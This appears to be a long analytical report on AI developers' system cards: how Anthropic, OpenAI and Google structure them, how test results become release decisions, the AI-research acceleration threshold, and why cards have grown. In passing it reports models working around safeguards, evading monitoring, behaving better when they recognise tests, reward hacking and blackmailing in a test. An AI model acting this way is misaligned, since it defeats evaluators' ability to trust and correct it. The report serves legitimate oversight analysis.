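Anthropic and OpenAI also report that recent models have sometimes worked around safeguards or shown some ability to evade monitoring. Evaluation awareness makes all these results harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. A week after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a clearer warning that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A good alignment score is therefore mostly evidence that the developer found less misbehaviour than before in the situations it tested.

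### Model welfare

The chapter on model welfare is the most distinctive part of Anthropic's cards. Anthropic interviews the model about its circumstances, offers it choices between tasks, and looks for signs of distress during training and use. Nobody knows whether AI models have experiences that matter morally, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had a mildly positive view of its circumstances, which was consistent across repeated interviews. Almost all the negative emotion Anthropic saw in ordinary use came from the model failing at a task. The model's most frequent concern was whether anyone should believe its answers, since it might be giving positive ones only because of its training.

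That concern is a good one, and it limits what a reader can conclude. The chapter can show whether a new model's statements about itself resemble the previous model's, but not whether they reflect anything real in the model. Mowshowitz, who reads these cards closely, found few surprises in the welfare chapter of the November card and left it to the end of his review.

### Capabilities

The last main chapter is the closest to advertising. In the Fable 5.1 card, it has eighteen groups of tests, covering programming, mathematics, office work, law, medicine, languages and other subjects.

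The launch post for Opus 5.5 describes a test in which Anthropic asked the model to cut loading times on every page of a web application. It succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 achieved smaller improvements and changed how the application behaved. A buyer can conclude that the new model is better at this kind of job, though Anthropic chose the example.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because scores in the same table may come from different test set-ups. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it usually takes other developers' scores from their publications or from public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs the tests itself.

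Capability scores also matter for safety. A jump in programming ability is a reason to test a model's hacking ability more closely, and any claim that a new model is "no more capable than the last model" depends on these scores.

### How OpenAI arranges the same material

OpenAI opens the GPT-6 Astra card, published on September 3, 2026, with the seven points it considers most important to know about the launch. One is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The next chapters cover training, internal deployment, harmful requests, resistance to attack, health, factual errors and alignment. The dangerous-capability ratings come after these chapters, whereas Anthropic puts them near the front of its cards.

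The Astra card has a separate chapter on internal deployment because OpenAI had decided that the model needed safeguards even inside the company. The chapter describes encrypting saved versions of the model, monitoring all use that involves tools, and alerting staff who can stop a job. A new model also has to pass alignment tests before employees can use it, and at first only some employees get access. Anthropic discusses related topics in the alignment chapter and the risk report.

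OpenAI also has dedicated tests for users under 18, in six categories that include eating disorders and emotional reliance. And it gives health a chapter, where one calculation deserves attention. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, tends to reward long ones, so OpenAI adjusts for length. On the professional version it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2, so its adjusted score is:

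68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7

Adjusting for answer length changes the ranking on the ordinary version of HealthBench. The older GPT-5.5 drops from 58.4 to 56.5, while Astra rises from 56.9 to 58.3. The adjustment is reasonable, since padding an answer doesn't improve the medical advice, but someone who saw only the adjusted scores wouldn't know that the ranking depended on it. OpenAI prints both sets of scores and the answer lengths.

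By the end of September, OpenAI had logged six updates to the card, including corrected health scores after it found a mistake in the test set-up. It had also added appendices on two smaller models and a new agent product. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for more specialised products, such as a cybersecurity version of GPT-6 and the company's image generator.

### Google, Meta and xAI

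Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October, a month before Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a newer model in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The report's title resembles the Safety and Security Model Report required by the EU's code, and its contents are close to what a regulator would want. It starts with safeguards, then covers each risk in much the same way: an overview, how harm could occur, an assessment against Google's thresholds (which it calls critical capability levels), and a conclusion. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons get twelve pages and cybersecurity seven. Each area of misuse also has a section on independent external testing.

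Google devotes fifteen pages to harmful manipulation, compared with two for influence campaigns in the Fable 5.1 card. Its long chapter on loss of control includes three pages of key assumptions behind its argument. This is useful because a reader who doubts an assumption can see which part of the argument depends on it. Google also uses some findings as headings. Someone who reads only the table of contents learns that Google sees no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and that humans remain involved even where it is automating parts of the work.

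Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download, was still recognisably a model card, with intended uses, training data and benchmark scores, followed by a short discussion of critical risks. It also reported that training had taken 7.38 million hours of computing time on Nvidia's H100 chips, and it estimated the resulting emissions. xAI published a brief card for Grok 4 in August 2025, weeks after releasing the model. Its three main headings covered the potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as dishonesty, and abilities that could be used for both good and harm.

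In their system cards, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each compare the model with their own thresholds, test whether people can get round the safeguards, look for misaligned behaviour and report some outside testing. They agree much less on how to measure any of it.

### What the cards leave out

Training data is the most obvious gap. OpenAI describes the data behind Astra in one sentence, which says that the datasets were diverse and that the company filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It doesn't explain why it says no more. Anthropic writes more about how it collects data than about what data it has, and its only explanation is the word "proprietary". Trade secrecy is a real concern, because a good mix of data is expensive to work out and easy to copy. A detailed list would also help anyone who wanted to sue over copyright, which is probably another reason the companies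 disclose so little.

The computing power used in training is missing too, although it determines which models SB 53 covers. Publishing it would help competitors estimate a developer's costs and methods, but Meta's Llama 4 card shows that a large company can do so. Outsiders could use the figure to judge whether a "modest upgrade" involved a little more training or a great deal.

The case for withholding test questions is stronger. Once a test is public, its answers can end up in the training data of later models, and those models' scores stop meaning much. Some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish, and tests that OpenAI builds from users' conversations raise privacy problems. OpenAI took a similar precaution in one of its own test sets. An attacking model that had played no part in training Astra wrote half the prompts, so that Astra couldn't do well just by having seen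 similar attacks.

Developers could publish a few harmless examples from each test, which would let readers judge whether it measures what its name suggests. Anthropic already prints the questions from its welfare interviews, and the EU's regulator receives at least five random samples from each relevant test.

Cards are also vague about safeguards. Anthropic says it set the filters on Opus 5.5 with a wider margin, but doesn't say how wide. Withholding the precise settings is reasonable because they would help attackers. But security doesn't justify leaving out how often the filters miss attacks or block harmless work, because customers and regulators need to know that.

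SB 53 does little to reveal these reasons, because its rule on explaining redactions doesn't help when the developer never wrote the passage. Risk reports can be more open about their gaps. Anthropic's August report includes a section on the scope of its redactions, though it refers to one of the models it assessed only as "Model 2".

### Contents by developer

| Developer and model | Main contents, in order | Unusual feature |
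|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Introduction; safety-framework evaluations; cyber; safeguards and harmlessness; agentic safety; alignment; model welfare; capabilities | A full chapter on model welfare |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Safety overview; data and training; internal deployment; harmful requests; resistance to attack; health; factual errors; alignment; dangerous-capability ratings | Tests for users under 18, and a dated log of changes |
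| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Introduction; safeguards; misuse risks; tests of the safeguards against misuse; loss of control | Fifteen pages on manipulation, and a list of key assumptions |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | Model details; intended use; computing and energy; training data; benchmarks; safeguards and critical risks | Computing time and emissions |
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | Potential for abuse; worrying tendencies; dual-use abilities | Political bias treated as a worrying tendency |

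### What a minimally useful card needs

A card could be far shorter than Anthropic's and still serve most of its readers. It would need:

1. The version that customers get, the versions that the developer tested, and how they differ.
2. Each threshold in the developer's safety framework, whether the model passes it, and how confident the developer is.
3. For every test behind those judgements, the task, the tools and number of attempts allowed, the score with its margin of error, and the previous model's score under the same conditions.
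4. Results with and without safeguards, clearly labelled, including how often the safeguards fail and how often they block harmless requests.
5. All the important regressions in one place. In the Opus 5.5 summary they are spread over several paragraphs.
6. The names of outside testers, how long they had, which versions they saw, and who controlled the final text.
7. The conclusions that rest on an earlier document, with the exact page.
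8. What the developer left out and why, whether or not the law requires an explanation.
9. A dated list of corrections, so that people who quoted the first version can find out that a number has changed.

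## How a test result becomes a release decision

The most important claim in a system card is usually that the new model does not cross a certain threshold. No test shows this directly. The developer's staff have to decide which danger to test for, which tasks can stand in for it, which version of the model to use, how much effort to put into drawing out its abilities, and what the scores mean. In his review of Anthropic's November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz writes that these judgements are ultimately "a function of vibes". As he describes it, Anthropic collects a lot of data, the numbers go up a bit, and it decides whether they are now too high. He adds that it usually decides well.

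### From a threat to a test

"Biological weapons" is too vague a threat to test for, so a developer has to describe how the harm would happen. Anthropic's second biology threshold, for example, concerns a model that could substitute for scarce specialists. A developer that picks the wrong threat can miss the danger even if it does everything else well.

Nobody can test that ability directly without working on a weapon, so testers choose a stand-in. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on one of two research problems with the model. One problem involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths. Graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without it. But no team's report has ever scored above 3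 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but bad at telling which ideas are new and which technical details matter.

Anthropic judged that the model remained below the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks how high a score would have changed that judgment. Unless a developer names that score beforehand, it can find a reason to discount almost any result. The test used in place of the real task may also be easier or harder than that task, and a team can only guess which unless it attempts the real one.

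### Which version, and how hard to push it

Slow tests often have to start before training ends. For the Mythos 5.2 card, METR (2026) tested an early snapshot and recorded its observations on September 23, 47 days before the release. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and thought, with some uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. To judge the released model, a reader has to assume that nothing important changed in those 47 days or find results in the card from tests of the final version.

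Testing many checkpoints can also make a passing result much weaker evidence, because a developer that runs the same tests on each one and keeps training until the model passes will always release a model that passes. A critic made this point about the Claude Opus 4 card in 2025. Anthropic researchers replied that they hadn't trained against their alignment tests in that way, but acknowledged that there were no tests they had deliberately ignored until the end.

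Weak elicitation is another risk. In the biology trial for Mythos 5.2, teams reported significant operational problems, and Anthropic suggested that the product and its tools, rather than the model's abilities, might be to blame. That may well be right, and if so, the results could understate what the model can do for a patient attacker, who could spend longer than the trial's 16 hours fixing the tools.

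### Comparing the score with something

A test can rule out an ability only if the model fails it. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR couldn't set a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

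Anthropic's own tests had run into the same problem by November 2025. A thread that wunan shared on the forum LessWrong points out that Anthropic described all its AI research tests as close to saturation in the Claude Opus 4.5 card. That left a survey in which heavy users of the model reported a median twofold speed-up. Surveys like this are poor substitutes for tests. METR (2026) said that a later one, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

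Comparisons with people have a similar weakness. The 15 working days in the biology trial are the graders' estimate of how long the work would take, not the measured time of a team working without the model.

### Outside testers

Outside evaluators can catch a developer's mistakes, but only those their access lets them find. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran its own tests to complement these. METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

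In this case, METR mostly checked whether the developer's evidence made sense and was consistent, but a reader who sees METR's name in a card could easily conclude that it verified the developer's claim. A later section covers how much outsiders can find out about a whole card.

### The judgement and the safeguards

Someone then has to decide, from mixed evidence, whether to release the model. The developer has a strong interest in the answer, and a close call can easily go in favor of releasing on schedule. When Anthropic published the Mythos 5.2 card, it was also planning to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Nothing suggests that this changed a rating, but it is a reason to want the full argument for the decision in writing.

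A developer that isn't sure whether a model has crossed a threshold can protect it as if it had. Anthropic was not certain of its biology judgement on Mythos 5.1, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the November release was again one model sold in two forms, Fable with strong safeguards and Mythos by application only. This arrangement makes safety depend less on getting the threshold exactly right and more on the safeguards, so the card also has to show that they work.

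### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a developer puts a model through 300 trials and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^300. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail up to about 1% of the time. (This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.) In a million similar uses, that would be up to about 10,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to be really different from one another. Running ten scenarios thirty times each gives much less assurance than running 300 scenarios once each.

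The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. In its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness using tools that examine the model's internal workings. In 43% of transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a real choice. Among earlier models, the figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

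Imagine that a model recognises some of the 300 trials and always behaves well in those. Only the others are informative:

| Share of trials the model recognises | Informative trials | Upper limit on the failure rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1.0% |
| 43% | 171 | 1.7% |
| 90% | 30 | 9.5% |

This is a pessimistic assumption, since a model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. That seems fair, because a reader who knows that awareness rose from 36% to 43% still doesn't know how far to discount the audit.

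In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that test awareness may be more common than it believes. This possibility already affects how people interpret results. The news site XenoSpectrum reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better in the institute's tests because of better training or because they recognized the tests.

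### Did Mythos 5.2 cross the AI research threshold?

AI that speeds up AI research could bring dangerous abilities sooner than anyone is ready for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks it down into two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
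2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic decided in its November 9 card that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger this threshold. Four days earlier, METR had published a much deeper study of the same question, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

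The figure of 1.9 comes from one part of that evidence, an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR fitted a trend to the scores of successive Anthropic models, including some unreleased ones, and compared the slope after October 2025 with the slope before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's own estimates had been rising too, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI).

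| Estimate | What it refers to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| About 1.7 times | Anthropic's later card for a Haiku model | Mowshowitz |
| About 1.9 times | METR's main analysis of the index | Brinsa |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The same, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | Brinsa |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same, under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | Brinsa |
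| 1.4 times | The same, with other developers' models included | Lorica |
| About 12 times | Staff's informal estimate of their own speed-up with the best internal model | Brinsa |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

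#### Anthropic's reasoning

Anthropic's case on this threshold had weakened over the year. In April, it argued that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity boost about ten times the one it was seeing. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a boost that large, around 40x, would far more than double progress.

Cotra does the same conversion and gets a much lower figure. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Easy ideas then run out sooner, raising the requirement to perhaps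 ten times. Staff now report a speedup of about 12 times. METR rightly treats these reports as very loose evidence, but they are consistent with a doubling under Cotra's conversion and would fall well short of one under Anthropic's April conversion.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In the week before the card came out, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

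In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low partly because the model remained well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers. That comparison is relevant to whether a model could run the research by itself, but much less relevant to whether the pace of research has doubled, because a tool can double a team's output without being able to replace anyone on it.

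#### The objection

Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's biology judgement in the same card and tentatively accepts its misalignment rating, but he rejects this decision. His objection, under a heading that accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers, starts from METR's estimate of 1.9, potentially up to 3. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the redacted report, also thinks the threshold has "already been crossed". METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the older models of mid-July had crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

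Much of the disagreement comes from the threshold's wording. METR compared recent progress with the average pace over 19 months, and noted that a slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could have inflated the ratio between the two. The threshold uses the *fastest* sustained pace before AI helped much, which would be a faster baseline if progress in those 19 months was slow. But AI may already have been helping a little during that period, which would make the ratio too low.

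The second condition is ambiguous as well. If AI accounts for 80% of METR's measured increase, then AI alone brought the pace to:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Cotra's condition requires only that the increase be plausibly due to AI, and an increase that is four-fifths due to AI would seem to qualify. A strict reader could still require AI to produce the whole doubling by itself, and 1.72 falls short of that.

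The range of 1.5 to 2.8 means the true figure could be above or below 2. Cotra's claim that the threshold has already been crossed is therefore somewhat too strong, but so is a finding that it hasn't been. METR calls this an early warning threshold, and an early warning ought to go off when the evidence is this close. Mowshowitz therefore seems right about the decision, even though nobody can be sure whether the threshold has been crossed. "We can't rule it out" would have been a better conclusion for the card, and it would have matched what Anthropic had told investors the week before.

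Readers can't settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason, especially for a company worried about the pace of AI. It also let METR disclose where redactions affected METR's conclusions. But METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

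The two documents also differ slightly in scope. A card covers one model, whereas the pace of research depends on everything a company uses internally, including models it never releases. The safeguards on Fable 5.2 do little about the risk from faster research at Anthropic, since customers aren't the ones speeding it up. The outside assessment in the card was METR's of September 23, which refers readers to the later study for a broader picture. A reader who stopped at the card would have missed that study's stronger findings.

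### Do the reports support their claims?

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, made a general version of this complaint, arguing that companies' reports on dangerous capabilities mostly don't support their conclusions. The companies published scores, some of them high, and declared the model safe enough, usually without explaining how one led to the other. He also thought they were eliciting too little from their models and telling outsiders too little to judge how serious that was. He first asked companies to report their results and explain how to interpret them, which would take little effort. He acknowledged that better elicitation and real accountability would take more.

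One reader replied with a different example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 card had made headlines for describing a test in which the model resorted to blackmail, yet it gave only a few lines of detail. Stein-Perlman answered that this wasn't his point. He was criticising the capability tests because the companies' case for safety rested on those, whereas Anthropic had said that it did not rest on the alignment tests. (Anthropic later published a full study of the blackmail.)

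Anthropic researchers defended the same card against a related criticism. They said they thought the model was safe to release because it wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and that the alignment assessment was never meant to prove it safe. One of them said that much of their evidence came from improvised probing that was hard to document, and that a report relying less on trust would have to be several times longer.

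That defence was reasonable in 2025, but it gets weaker with every release. If safety depends on what a model can't do, capability tests have to be able to show those limits, and METR couldn't find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities with 38 of its hardest tasks. The same researcher also suggested letting neutral experts read the internal evidence and say whether they agree with the conclusion. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came fairly close to this, and the experts did not quite agree with the conclusion on the most contested threshold.

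There is some systematic evidence for Stein-Perlman's view. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no disclosure) through 1 (minimal) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what was tested (1.25), lower for assumptions (0.56), and lowest for the testers' access and resources (0.35) and how the testers were chosen and paid (0.15). The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests, and current cards do better on some points. METR, for example, now opens its summaries by disclosing that nobody paid it and who could edit the text.

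STREAM, a reporting standard that a group of researchers proposed in August 2025, goes directly at the missing explanation. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and started with tests for chemical and biological risks. For each test, the developer should say:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and what result would indicate that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability
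- how the test works and how the developer scores it, with a sample question
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards, and how it elicited the model's best performance
- the results, with their uncertainty, and how people did on the same test
- how the results, taken together, led to the conclusion

The template is three pages long, so the work of filling it in is a poor excuse for ignoring it. The first item would have answered Mowshowitz's question about the biology trial, because Anthropic would have had to say in advance what score would be worrying.

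It would have helped less with AI research, where Anthropic had published a numerical threshold, a factor of two, months before. But Anthropic had no rule for an estimate of 1.9 with a margin of error on both sides. A developer could add a one-sentence rule, for instance that it will treat a threshold as crossed whenever the estimate's uncertainty range includes it.

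## How long the cards have become, and why

The STREAM template would add a few pages to a system card, which hardly matters when the card already has hundreds. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 had only six pages of assessment. Two years later, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had 319 pages.

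| Published | Anthropic's card for | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 | 6 of assessment |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A little over 40 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 120 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 147 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 150 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 212 |
| April 7, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 244 |
| Later in April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 232 |
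| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 319 |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 212 |

Some of these figures are approximate. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in May 2025 that the Claude 4 card had 120 pages, nearly three times as many as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, so the earlier card must have had a little over 40. The last chapter of the Sonnet 4.5 card ends on page 147. *Claude Opus 4.5* (Mowshowitz, 2025) calls that model's card a "150 page book", presumably a round number. The count for Opus 4.6 comes from *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), and 212 is also the number on the last page of the Fable 5.1 card.

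The cards have sometimes shrunk. The Opus 4.7 card was 12 pages shorter than the Mythos Preview card, and Anthropic made the Fable 5.1 card a third shorter than the Fable 5 card. That cut may not last. Judging by the section headings in Mowshowitz's review, the November card for Fable 5.2 brings back a section from the Fable 5 card, on alignment testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which the Fable 5.1 card had dropped.

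Other developers publish shorter documents. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reportedly has 77 pages, and Google's report on Gemini 3 has 26. OpenAI's cards are getting longer too, judging by the GPT-6 Astra card, where the dangerous-capability ratings start on page 71.

Pages are a crude measure, because one page may hold a single chart and the next 500 words. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected roughly 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards for the newsletter Free Systems. They put the average system card at about 30,700 words. These two figures don't cover the same documents, as a division shows:

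476,000 / 22 ≈ 21,600

The higher average, 30,700 words, excludes the shorter model cards and covers only system cards. At most 15 of the 22 documents can be system cards, because 16 of that average length would exceed the collection's total word count. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for prose easier than that of system cards, the average system card takes a little over two hours to read and the whole collection takes about 33 hours.

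### What fills the pages

Contents lists show which chapters grew. Anthropic gave honesty and reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score) their own chapters in the Sonnet 4.5 card. It later moved them into the alignment chapter, so the table includes them under alignment for every card.

| Part of the card | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 9 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
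| Safety-framework evaluations | 25 | 35 | 42 | 31 |
| Cyber | 14 | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 9 | 25 | 18 | 18 |
| Agentic safety | 7 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| Alignment | 74 | 60 | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 9 | 41 | 34 | 27 |
| Capabilities | 0 | 33 | 56 | 40 |
| Appendix | 0 | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| Total | 147 | 232 | 319 | 212 |

Anthropic's system card grew by 172 pages between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5, and the largest share, 56 pages, was capability results rather than a safety subject. The Sonnet 4.5 card had no chapter for capability results. Anthropic added them quickly, and on November 24, 2025, it inserted a capability section numbered 2.22 in the Opus 4.5 card to report one more benchmark. Alignment accounts for another 45 pages of the growth, model welfare for 25 and safety-framework evaluations for 17.

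The alignment chapter already took up 65 of the Sonnet 4.5 card's roughly 147 pages (44%), even without honesty and reward hacking. Its section on the model's internal workings was 26 pages, longer than any other chapter. In the Fable 5 card, the alignment chapter is 119 pages, one fewer than the entire Claude 4 card.

Much of that chapter exists because Anthropic wasn't sure how far to trust its own tests. The automated audit takes up about 21 pages of the Fable 5 card. Another 56 cover the model's internal workings and the reliability of the assessment, including 14 on evaluation awareness.

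Anthropic also cut this material the most. The equivalent parts of the Fable 5.1 card take up about 15 pages, and this cut accounts for roughly 40 of the 107 pages saved. The card also no longer has separate sections on how well the model follows its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and how it reasons about decision theory. Together, those sections took up nine pages in June.

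Model welfare is the clearest example of a new subject making the cards longer. The Claude 4 card had a chapter on it in May 2025, and the Sonnet 4.5 card gave it nine pages. In the Mythos Preview card it ran from page 144 to 182, according to a reader's notes titled *Section 5: Model Welfare Assessment*. Workroom Productions lists a psychologist's analysis and the model's responses to an irritating, repetitive prompt among that card's contents.

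A wider release can also create new risks. Unlike Mythos Preview, Fable 5 went on general sale, so Anthropic had to spend about two pages considering whether a misaligned model could do harm while working for another AI developer or a government.

The agentic safety chapter has grown only from seven pages to between 11 and 13. It grew partly because each way of using an agent needs its own tests. The Claude 4 card described one set of about 600 prompt injection scenarios that covered coding, web browsing and tasks such as managing email. The Fable 5.1 card gives separate results for coding, computer use and browsing, across six pages. Agents also lengthen other chapters. For example, the Fable 5 card has eight pages on how well several copies of the model work together.

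Sections on external testing add even less length, filling roughly 14 of the 319 pages in the Fable 5 card and 7 of the 212 in the Fable 5.1 card. Cutting them would barely shorten either document, and they are some of the most valuable pages in each because they contain the evidence that depends least on Anthropic's own judgement.

### Causes with weaker evidence

The only evidence that legal duties made the cards much longer is the timing. The cards grew from about 150 pages to 212 between November 2025 and February 2026, and California's SB 53 took effect in between. But the Claude 4 card was already 120 pages long before either the European or the Californian duties applied. SB 53 requires only summaries, and the law didn't change between June and September, when Anthropic cut 107 pages.

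The passages that clearly serve a legal purpose are short. The Fable 5.1 card names the Californian and European rules, refers readers to Anthropic's compliance framework and identifies the company's Irish subsidiary as the provider in Europe, all on one page. The law may have a larger indirect effect. The Fable 5 card says Anthropic engages outside evaluators as part of its compliance framework, so some of the testing described in the cards may exist because of the law. Lawyers may also prefer including a doubtful finding to explaining later why the company left it out, though this is a guess.

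Another common explanation is that developers keep old tests after models have saturated them. For example, the Fable 5.1 card has two pages on the simulated influence campaign that Anthropic thought was saturated, and the Fable 5 card has results for both the first and second versions of a finance test. But Anthropic also drops tests. GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, had a section in June but not in September. The number of multimodal tests (those using images, charts or screens) fell from nine to four, and the pages covering them fell from 12 to seven.

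Old tests are worth keeping for a while because, as Campsie and colleagues note, results from a new version of a test can't be compared with those of earlier models. Saturated safety tests are also worth keeping because they can show when a model gets worse. A science test on which every model scores 98% doesn't help a buyer choose between them, but a developer whose model refuses 98% of dangerous requests still needs to know if the next one refuses only 90%. Fable 5 got worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic could see this only because it had kept running the tests.

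The effect of comparisons with earlier models on a card's length is harder to measure, since they mostly add columns to tables and lines to charts. They can even shorten a card by letting the developer rely on an assessment it has already published.

Easier testing may matter more than any of these causes. Other AI models help run and grade Anthropic's automated audit, so adding a scenario takes little staff time. Leaving out a result, however, requires a decision that someone may later have to defend. Both would tend to make cards longer, but Anthropic hasn't published anything that shows by how much.

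### Is length a fault?

The best argument for long cards is that readers use the details. Willison went through the Claude 4 card within days and found that, with its safeguards on, Opus 4 stopped 89% of prompt injection attacks in one test. He pointed out that even 99% would be a failing grade in software security. Without safeguards, Opus 4 stopped 71%, slightly fewer than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 74%. He also copied out a prompt that had greatly reduced the new models' tendency to cheat on programming tasks, which other programmers could use straight away. A ten-page version would probably leave all of this out. The card was already nearly three times as long as the last one, but Willison wanted more detail. His main complaint about what was missing was that Anthropic discussed its carbon footprint without giving figures.

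Short cards also attract complaints. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that OpenAI doesn't produce the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic does, and called OpenAI's card "stingy" by comparison.

Critics on the other side often complain about proportion. taejavu's *Critique of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview System Card* objected that only seven of the card's 244 pages explained why the model was too dangerous to release. The objection is fair, since Anthropic's reasons for not offering the model to the public took up about 3% of the document, while model welfare took up 16%. Seven pages can be enough for a good argument, but the critique found these superficial.

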